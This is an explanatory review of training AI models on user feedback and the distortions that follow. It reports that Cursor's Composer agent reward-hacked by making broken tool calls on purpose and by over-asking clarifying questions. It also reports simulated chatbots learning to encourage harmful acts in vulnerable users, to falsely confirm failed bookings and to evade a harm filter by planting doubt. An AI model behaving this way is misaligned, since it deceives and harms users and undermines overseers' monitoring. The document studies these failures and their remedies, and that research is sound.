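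The reward rule takes care of this. In the simplified form that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. The real rule also takes account of the size of the edit and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Training works properly only with reactions to the current model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every hour and a half to two hours.

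The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Training on reactions therefore made the product less intrusive without reducing the number of suggestions people accepted, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 253, so rejections would fall from 750 to 537.

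Cursor's rule penalizes every suggestion a user refuses, and refusing is as easy as continuing to type. Douyin's formula for alerts, by contrast, subtracts something only when a user switches them off.

However, the rule rewards careless acceptances as much as good ones. Suppose programmers accept a suggestion 30 percent of the time but delete it again in half of those cases. The expected reward is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the model shows it, although only 15 percent of people had a use for it. The same problem arises with the two news alerts from the earlier example. With a threshold of 5 percent instead of 25, the expected reward would be 0.01 for the plain alert, which 6 percent of people tap, and 0.07 for the teasing one, which 12 percent tap. A penalty for refusals reduces the number of cues, but the remaining cues that get the most taps still receive the highest reward.

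Careless acceptance is probably less of a problem with code than with news. A programmer who accepts a bad edit usually has to fix it within minutes, which discourages pressing Tab without looking. Cursor doesn't report how often people undo what they accept.

How a system defines rejection also affects what it learns. In a similar system that an outside project built with open software, the editor logs a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*. If a programmer read a long suggestion for 15 seconds and then accepted it, the editor would presumably still log a rejection. This rule penalises some suggestions that users stop to consider, and so favours those they can approve at a glance.

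### A coding agent that avoided bad marks

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied messages. The agent also responded 10.3 percent faster, which may by itself have prevented some complaints.

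Whether an edit stays in the code is a better signal than whether the programmer accepted it, because the programmer has had time to change their mind. It still doesn't reveal errors that nobody notices. The programmers in Wen's experiment missed many errors even when they ran their own tests, and code with such errors could stay in place for a long time.

The training also produced two cases of reward hacking. The first involved the tool calls that Composer makes, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor initially discarded any training example that contained a broken call. Composer then began to make broken calls on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures never counted. Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30 percent chance of success. A valid attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call scores 0.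 Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. That is often the right thing to do, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply. The team noticed the fall in its monitoring data and changed the reward.

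In both cases, the agent had found a way to score 0 when it was likely to get a negative score. Tab also scores 0 when it does nothing, which keeps the number of suggestions down. This is useful for Tab because a missing suggestion barely inconveniences the programmer, whereas someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug is waiting for an answer.

These hacks could work without any user reaction, reflexive or otherwise. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking in a later model, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks where automated tests rather than users supplied the reward.

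Clarifying questions show how much depends on the details of the reward. Meta's thumbs models undervalued them because users gave the thumb later, and training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions. Cursor's reward led its model to ask too many clarifying questions. None of these signals measured whether a question was worth asking.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier with real users but also more likely to be noticed, because those users are trying to get work done. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. Most of what can go wrong comes from rewards that don't meet this condition. Rewards based on reactions to code are more likely to meet it than those based on reactions to a pleasant chat, because people depend on code and go back to it.

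They also expect agents to work on their own for hours, with users returning only to judge the finished result. Feedback would then be rarer, but clearer because people would be rating a complete piece of work, and it should be closer to considered approval. But it would be harder to tell which of the agent's many steps had led to the approval. Meta had a small version of this problem when people waited until the end of a conversation to give a heart reaction.

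## Simulated training on user feedback

OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days, so nobody knows where further training would have led. Researchers can answer this kind of question with a simulation, where they can keep training until the reward stops rising without giving real people bad advice. The drawback is that they also have to decide how the simulated users behave.

### Recommenders that change their audience

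Early simulations of this kind modelled recommender systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender whose developers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its accuracy by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience, for example by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

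A common safeguard is to train the system only on immediate results, so that it gains nothing by giving up a click today to make its audience easier to please next month. Krueger and colleagues showed that this safeguard can fail. They wrote a small game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and earns it a full point on the next move. A learner that considers only the current move should always defect, and the ordinary learners almost always did.

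The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 per move and one that always defects scores −0.5, so the cooperators multiply even though none of them looks ahead. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. A company does something similar if it trains several recommenders on immediate clicks, gives each its own users, and keeps whichever has the best figures at the end of the month.

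Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing one type of article made readers more interested in that type, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. In most runs, only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. The goal and the readers were the same under both methods, so the larger shift came from the training method. Some shift was expected, because the researchers had made the readers easy to influence.

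They tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that any benefit from changing an audience went to a different learner. This worked well in the small game but not on the news site.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking for such shifts before releasing a recommender. Their method trains a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose, then uses it to infer users' preferences and simulate how those preferences would change under a new recommender. Training then rewards the recommender for items that users would value under three sets of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations.

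The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table values the items that users chose under three recommenders.

| Preferences used to value the items | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

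The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. The items users ended up choosing had no value by their original tastes. Rewarding all three sets of preferences reversed this but reduced engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, but a company might consider the drop large.

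The figures in the table come from recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. A real company would have to train on the network's imitation of its users, and training that way worked almost as well. The network overestimated how much the manipulative recommender's chosen items were worth by users' starting preferences, giving 1.28 when the true value was −0.08, but it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

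The method wouldn't remove contamination. It assumes that people tend to choose what they like, so it would count a provoked click as a sign of liking. As in the news simulation, the users really do come to want what they are shown. Chatbot researchers have since simulated a different problem, in which users reward replies that are bad for them.

### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs

The theory of influenceable rewards assumed an AI that already knew how people would react. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn this by trial and error. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and placed it in four settings.

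| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to gamble, drink, steal or do something else harmful | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see that | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Play down the risks, so that more users try it |
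| Politics | The user's question reveals a political leaning | Agree, however extreme the view |

A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the top sixteenth of conversations by rating and a thumbs-down to the bottom sixteenth, and discarded the rest. They did this because real people give feedback only occasionally, and the simulated users were bad at imitating that.

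They then trained the chatbot with *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which makes replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same question. The new version held fresh conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

KTO relies on random variation between replies rather than searching for manipulative tactics, and the original chatbot hardly ever encouraged anything harmful. But some of its replies were slightly more indulgent than others and got higher ratings, and each round of training started from the more indulgent replies of the last. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asks for permission to take medication from work and sell it. The trained chatbot calls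 the plan clever and explains how to keep anyone from noticing.

The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. All of these are small models from 2024. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective, but they couldn't confirm this for longer conversations. Training on conversations of up to ten turns became unstable and did not make the chatbot noticeably more harmful.

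### Targeting 2 percent of users

Not everyone who seeks help with a gambling habit wants the chatbot to approve of gambling, so the researchers created two kinds of user for the therapy setting. Vulnerable users rated encouragement highly, and notes available to the chatbot described them as gullible or dependent on it. The other users preferred the chatbot to discourage them, and their notes described them as independent.

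Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice. To illustrate why with invented ratings, suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and discouragement 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. The average rating is then 2.14 if the chatbot encourages everyone, 7.92 if it discourages everyone, and 8.02 if it encourages only the vulnerable users. A company watching its average rating would barely notice the 0.1 improvement over discouraging everyone, but training can still pick it up because it labels each conversation separately.

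The blog version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of vulnerable users matters more than their share. If only 0.1 percent of a service's 100 million users were vulnerable, that would still be 100,000 people.

The chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users without notes describing them as gullible. In one variation, the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another, both kinds of user looked the same at first, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent with the others. The chatbot can thus mistake people who would have given sound feedback for vulnerable users and give them harmful replies.

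Standard tests mostly missed the change. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely moved after training, and when only 2 percent of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores didn't differ from the original model's. The benchmark questions contain no sign of a vulnerable user, so the chatbot answers them normally. Adding such signs might expose the problem, but developers would have to know which ones to add.

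### Fixes that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed in examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets. This hardly reduced the harm, even when such examples made up 75 percent of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the fix had worked.

Next, they had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using vetoed replies as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere, and two problems remained.

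In the therapy setting, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. Among the conversations that passed, the slightly more indulgent ones still got higher ratings. The researchers think the chatbot extrapolated from that difference to replies far worse than any it had trained on. By the end, the filter rejected almost every therapy conversation. If this explanation is right, removing harmful examples isn't enough, and developers would also have to check that the ratings don't favour the worse of two acceptable replies.

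In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to book, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The filter rarely caught this, although its input included the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The new tactic is arguably worse than the lie, because users who have changed their minds may never suspect anything, whereas they would eventually discover that they had no ticket.

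Asking the trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying didn't help either. In its reasoning, the chatbot almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer looking there for bad intentions would mostly have found concern for the user. In an extreme test, the chatbot recommended a drug in 19 of 20 attempts even though, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain it would kill this user.

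### Users who react as instructed

The simulated users liked harmful replies because the researchers instructed them to. For one therapy scenario, the researchers wrote that the vulnerable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". For the booking setting, they wrote that the user doesn't like errors. In the advice setting, users who try the harmful activity always enjoy it, which the researchers call unrealistic.

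The faulty reaction is therefore an assumption of the experiment, not a result. The experiment also can't show that the reaction is reflexive, because a language model told to favour approval has no slower judgement to bypass. The booking users, like the people in Wen's study who accepted wrong answers, approve because they are missing information.

The chatbot's instructions in the booking setting may also have helped it learn to hide errors sooner, because they mentioned that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot told them. The same instructions forbade it to give ticket details that hadn't come from a successful search, so its false confirmations broke a rule.

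None of this undermines the main result, which is conditional. If some users reward harmful replies and the chatbot can recognise those users, ordinary training on their feedback is enough to produce targeted manipulation, even if nobody intends it. That wasn't obvious beforehand, because the chatbot's safety training might have prevented it.

The experiment can't show how often real people reward such replies. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority would be enough, which is a good reply to the objection that most people are sensible. But it doesn't establish that training a real service would have the same result. Meta's live training on heart reactions, which also included rewards for helpfulness and safety, produced needless goodbyes and extra cheerfulness.

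### Later tests with simulated and real people

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a less leading set-up. They gave each of 20 simulated audience members a persona and had them choose between two sales pitches, two campaign statements or two social media posts. They then trained two small models on the majority's choices. One version of the training also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons.

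The increases sound larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. The largest relative increase, 189 percent more disinformation in social media posts, was a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Disinformation from the other model was the one exception, falling from 7.8 to 5.5 or 6.6 percent, depending on the training method. The audience also did not clearly reward every kind of harm. One model's misleading sales claims rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, while its success with simulated customers improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

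In El and Zou's study, real people also read pairs of sales texts and preferred the trained model's text in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. So the simulated customers' preferences predicted those of real people to some extent. But the comparison doesn't show that people preferred the false claims, since most of the texts contained none.

Better evidence on real feedback comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two versions of a small Llama model on ratings that people in 75 countries had given chatbot replies in 2023. Two years later, they asked 530 of the same people to try the trained versions. Nobody had told these people what to like, and they rated the trained versions 4 to 6 points higher out of 100 than the original. Training also made the model more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.6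 points.

The change is in the direction the simulations predicted, but far milder. People also rewarded good qualities more than flattery. With reply length held constant, an extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher, and an extra point of specific, tailored content went with a rating 4.9 points higher. However, Kirk and colleagues trained on a fixed set of old ratings, so their result covers a single pass through the feedback loop, whereas Williams's chatbot got worse over repeated passes.

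GPT-4o also simulated each of the 530 participants, using that person's profile. The simulated participants ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones did overall, but they were much worse at predicting individual preferences. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o picked the person's favourite model 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The participants' own ratings matched their stated favourite 69 percent of the time. Simulated users are therefore more reliable for averages than for individuals, which matters because Williams's most worrying result concerns a small group of users.

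A chatbot in training can also learn to exploit faults that only simulated users have. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with a chatbot's mistakes, so that the chatbot learns to win their approval without completing the task. It addresses this by training the simulator to behave more like real users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) gives simulated users a hidden evaluation of each reply. It reports that simulators whose hidden evaluation was only a rating gave the most accurate feedback but behaved least like real users. Adding written thoughts made the simulators more realistic but their feedback somewhat less accurate.

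More realistic simulated users would help estimate how often harmful replies get a thumbs-up, but they wouldn't help distinguish considered approval from reflex, because a simulator that perfectly imitated people's ratings would also reproduce the ratings they regret.

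## Methods for separating considered approval from reflex

Engineers and researchers have tried to learn more from the reactions people stand by, and less from the rest, by randomising what people see, studying when they come back, asking them later, reading what they write, and giving doubtful signals less weight. None of these methods measures considered approval directly, and each removes a different part of the problem.

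### Randomised data collection

*Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes the feedback loop in the part of Pinterest's site that recommends images related to the one a user is looking at. The first ranking model learned from people's reactions to results that no such model had ranked, and it made users over 30 percent more likely to save or click a result. Some months later the team trained a new model with the same inputs on fresher data, and it couldn't beat the old one. By then the logged reactions covered only images that the old model had already placed near the top.

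The team therefore answered a small percentage of requests with a random sample of the candidate images, in random order. Each user got these unranked results only occasionally, because they were worse. Models trained on this small set of requests did better than models trained on the ordinary log.

Random ordering prevents the previous model's ranking from determining which images get a chance to be seen. It doesn't correct for the appeal of the image itself, since a misleading picture will draw clicks in any position. Pinterest reduced that problem separately by training on whether people saved an image rather than whether they clicked it.

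A service could also randomise the cue. If Netflix switched off autoplay for a random 2 percent of viewers and trained its recommender only on their viewing, the labels would no longer include the minutes that autoplay adds. In the earlier example, the drama would move back above the dating show. Instagram already withholds alerts at random, but it uses the results in an uplift model to find the people whom alerts affect most.

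This works only for cues that engineers can detach from the content, which rules out teasing headlines and compliments.

### Inferring approval from return visits

People may watch one more video on impulse, but coming back next week looks more like a decision. Four researchers at Meta built a method on this idea. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that every visit makes further visits more likely for a while, and that the effect of impulse fades faster than the effect of real usefulness. At time t, a user arrives at the rate

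λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s))]

The sum runs over the times s of the user's earlier visits. μ is the background rate of visits. α₁ is the expected number of extra visits that the session at time s triggers directly through impulse, and α₂ is the corresponding number for utility. Both depend on what the user saw in that session. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, and the utility effect fades at the slower rate β₂.

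Suppose time is measured in days, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. An evening of gossip has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and an evening of tutorials has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each triggers half an extra visit on average, so a company that only counted return visits would rate them equally, even though the timing of those visits differs.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after gossip | Extra visits per day after tutorials |
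|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of values fits the pattern of visits, so enough data will separate the two effects. The effects must fade at different speeds, the sessions must vary enough in content, and what the platform shows must not depend on when the user visited before. The last condition is hard to meet because real recommenders update on every visit.

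The method was tested only on synthetic data generated from the same formula. Recommending items by estimated utility achieved the highest possible utility in the simulation. Optimising a mixture of utility and moreishness achieved roughly half as much once the two conflicted even slightly. When both effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate a user's impulsive tastes from their considered ones.

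It also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would take 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people who behave alike, which would help if those people also have similar tastes.

### Why people come back

The proof separates a fast effect from a slow one and assumes that the slow one is utility, but habits are slow too. The habitual Facebook posters in Anderson and Wood's study kept posting at their usual rate whatever reactions they got. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people returned to a service out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive use, but argue that return visits should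 at least be a better signal of utility than clicks, because other studies have found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention. That seems reasonable for an average over many users, but it offers little protection to the heaviest users.

Reminders cause a similar confusion. Suppose an app sends an alert every morning for a week after each visit. If the alerts work, visits will stay elevated for a week before falling, and the formula will attribute much of that slow decline to utility. A company would have to record which visits followed an alert and model them separately. It would also have to avoid targeting the number of daily users because, as Agarwal and colleagues warn, a company can raise that number by designing sessions that leave people wanting more, so that they keep returning on impulse.

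Retention data have biases of their own, even when nobody acts on impulse. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a service that the same number of people join in every period. Each user then leaves with probability

(1 − q)(1 − e)

where q is the quality of the recommendations they get and e is a loyalty that the service can't observe. In one simulation, a new recommender raises q from 0.25 to 0.44 for one half of the newcomers and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for the other half. In the first period the share of users who leave falls from 14.1 to 13.6 percent, so a short A/B test favours the change. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period, but it eventually settles 3.5 percent below it. The harm is small for each person but falls on the group that supplies most of the long-standing users, and it takes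 time to add up.

Ma's result is theoretical and uses numbers chosen to produce the reversal, but slow adjustment is also a problem in practice. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on what technology companies have learned from their experiments, reports that changes to a social media feed take around a month to have half their eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds up exponentially, it reaches only 29 percent of its final size by the end of a two-week test. Subscription services have the further difficulty that people may decide whether to stay only once every 30 days.

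### Ratings given after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary RLHF asks people for ratings before they know how things will turn out, like a customer rating a pleasant shop assistant before the television has arrived. The rater has to predict the outcome, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making that prediction too optimistic. *RLHS* proposes showing the rater what happens next before asking for the rating.

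Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones is unethical, so they simulate them:

1. A language model playing a customer asks the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A simulator works out the result, for example that the television doesn't have the 8K resolution the customer needed.
4. The customer, now knowing this, compares the service with that of another chatbot reply.
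5. The developers train the chatbot on these comparisons.

The simulator may be wrong about what happens. But if developers leave the conversation out of the simulator's input, the chatbot can't influence those errors, so it gains nothing by misleading the customer about the outcome.

Liang and colleagues compared training on immediate ratings with training on ratings given with hindsight, using small Llama models in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendation and course advice. They scored true utility as −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both.

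Two hundred participants then shopped with the help of one of two trained chatbots. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Those who had bought something could return it, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
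| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary A/B test would miss the problem because, as the first row shows, people liked both chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought. With the hindsight-trained chatbot, even the immediate ratings correlated with true utility, so honest answers also made quick feedback more informative.

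This is the best experimental result for any of the remedies, but the task suited the method. The researchers gave participants a requirement that a product either met or didn't, whereas no simulator can predict with much confidence how a quarrel with a friend would have ended. Participants who bought nothing also got no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase might not be penalized. The chatbot in Williams's booking experiment learned to do this with trips.

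The participants had been misinformed, and hindsight gave them the missing fact. Someone who reacted reflexively needs a second look more than new facts. For an alert, asking the person the next day may be enough, without a simulation. Hindsight also can't help where the system has changed the person in the meantime, as with Bob the conspiracy theorist.

Later ratings may still contain some of the original temptation. In the model of Anwar and colleagues, let u be an item's enrichment, v its temptation, a the weight on enrichment when choosing, and b the larger weight on enrichment when rating. The two scores are

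c = au + (1 − a)v

r = bu + (1 − b)v

and eliminating v gives

u = [(1 − a)r − (1 − b)c] / (b − a)

Two contaminated signals can yield an uncontaminated one. In the earlier example, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the reality show scores higher than the documentary on both choice (7.2 to 3.8) and rating (6 to 5), but the formula recovers the true enrichment values, 8 for the documentary and 3 for the reality show.

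In practice nobody knows a and b. An error in the rating also grows by a factor of (1 − a)/(b − a), which is 3.5 here and rises as choosing and rating become more alike. Anwar and colleagues' estimation method outperformed recommenders that ignore temptation, both in simulations and on a public dataset of film ratings, but they haven't tried it on a live service.

### Reading what users write

Chatbot users often explain their reaction in their next message, with comments such as "that's the wrong file" or "I asked for a shorter one", while a heart or thumb gives no reason. Reading such messages would also reveal when someone is only trying to leave a companion app.

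Researchers have disagreed about whether these comments help much. In an earlier study, a language model revised its answers with and without the user's comments, and an automatic judge rated the revisions made without them higher. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suspected that the judge was unreliable. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and planted errors in good answers to them. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would erase every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers with different amounts of simulated feedback.

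| Feedback the model received | Errors fixed, larger model | Errors fixed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The second row is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. For both models, most of the benefit came from the words.

The pattern held for 1,000 comments from real conversations. The larger model resolved 89 percent of the complaints when given them and 70 percent when not, while the smaller model resolved 53 percent and 26 percent. The judge, a stronger model than either, should always have preferred the revision made with feedback when only that revision had fixed the problem, but it did so 34 percent of the time for the larger model's revisions to real conversations. Judges seem to miss the errors that models can't find by themselves and to reward changes of style instead.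 Developers who replace users with an automatic judge would therefore lose information that only the users have.

The figures for real conversations are less certain than the others. A language model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and it agreed only weakly with a human (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the planted errors, kappa was 0.81. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers rather than training a model on the feedback, though they expect the benefit to carry over to training.

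The main limitation for studying contamination is that the researchers discarded positive comments, because they were studying how to repair answers. Their results support learning from complaints. A user who writes "thank you, you understand me so well" after a chatbot compliments them may have given it no more thought than clicking a heart. Complaints can also mislead. Every planted error was real, but outside the laboratory people also object to correct answers, and a chatbot trained to satisfy every objection would become more sycophantic.

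Some complaints apply only to the person who makes them, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan. A language model judged 48 percent of the real complaints relevant to everyone asking the same question. Developers who use this method need a filter like this to separate personal complaints from general ones, and the filter makes mistakes too.

### Giving the signal less influence

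All these methods try to clean the signal. It is cheaper to leave it as it is and let it count for less.

In 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. Watch time has since turned out to need supplementing with other measures too.

Zou and colleagues tested a small version of this change on a Chinese video service that had counted every click as a sign of interest. Under the new rule, a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they usually do. Shorter views counted as dislike in two test groups and as weak interest in the other two. Each group had 80,000 users and was tested for a week. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 0.15 to 0.67 percent on average, while time spent fell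 by 1.2 to 1.8 percent in three groups and didn't change in the fourth.

Daily results varied by far more than that, from −1.8 to +2.7 percent, so no single group's result is convincing. The groups are more convincing together, since retention was higher than in the control group on 21 of the 28 days. Zou and colleagues interpret the lost viewing time as time people hadn't wanted to spend. That interpretation fits the results, but they didn't ask the users in these tests. The rule also can't detect when people watch a video to the end and then regret it.

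The right weight for a contaminated signal is usually low but not zero. In the earlier example, the variances were 1 for approval, 3 for the cue effect and 2 for the survey distortion, so approval makes up 25 percent of the variance in behaviour and 33 percent of the variance in survey answers. If the two distortions are independent, their errors partly cancel, and approval's share rises to 45 percent in a score that weights behaviour at 40 percent and the survey at 60 percent. If the distortions share a cause and have a covariance of 1, approval's share is only 37.5 percent even with the best weights. Hearts therefore add less information to ratings when the same warm feeling inflates both.

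Giving hearts a low weight may also fail, because even a tiny reward for them decides between two replies that are equally helpful and safe. Meta's chatbot said "bye" nearly three times as often with a weight of only 0.1.

Developers can also limit how far training moves the model. As Wang and colleagues note, RLHF often includes a penalty for departing from the original model, measured by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If k is the weight on the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of one reply against another by

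e^(d/k)

where d is the difference in their rewards. Suppose 1 percent of replies contain a needless farewell, which earns one extra point. With k at 0.5 the share grows to about 7 percent, and with k at 0.25 to about 36 percent. The penalty puts a ceiling on the damage, but it holds back real improvements just as firmly.

The strictest limit is to keep reactions out of training and use them only for monitoring. A measure that nobody optimises should stay informative longer, and a fall in use exposed the failure of Meta's version 12. But a team that releases whichever version gets the most hearts is still selecting for hearts, though more slowly than an automatic process would.

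### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised data collection | Worse results for a small share of requests | Better models on a live service (Pinterest) | The item's own pull; cues that are part of the content |
| Inference from return visits | Long histories, slow experiments | A proof and synthetic data | Counts habits and reminders as approval |
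| Ratings after the consequences | Delay, or building a simulator | Simulated training and a 200-person study | Outcomes that are hard to check; people the system has changed |
| Reading written feedback | Running a language model over conversations | Better revisions of single answers; no training yet | Provoked praise, mistaken complaints |
| Less influence for the signal | Little engineering; slower gains | Week-long tests on a live service | Leaves the bias in place and weakens good signals too |

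Some of these remedies measure what others miss. Random assignment measures what a cue does, and a later question measures whether people welcome it. A news app could send its plain and teasing alerts at random and, a day later, ask a sample of those who tapped whether they were glad they had. Multiplying each alert's taps by the share who say yes gives 60 × 5/6 = 50 welcome taps for the plain alert and 120 × 1/3 = 40 for the teasing one, which correctly ranks the plain alert higher.

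With 150 answers for each version, the margin of error would be about as large as the ten-tap difference, so the company would want several hundred, which any large service could collect. The people who answer would have to be typical of those who tapped, and they might not remember a cue as mild as a closing question the next day.
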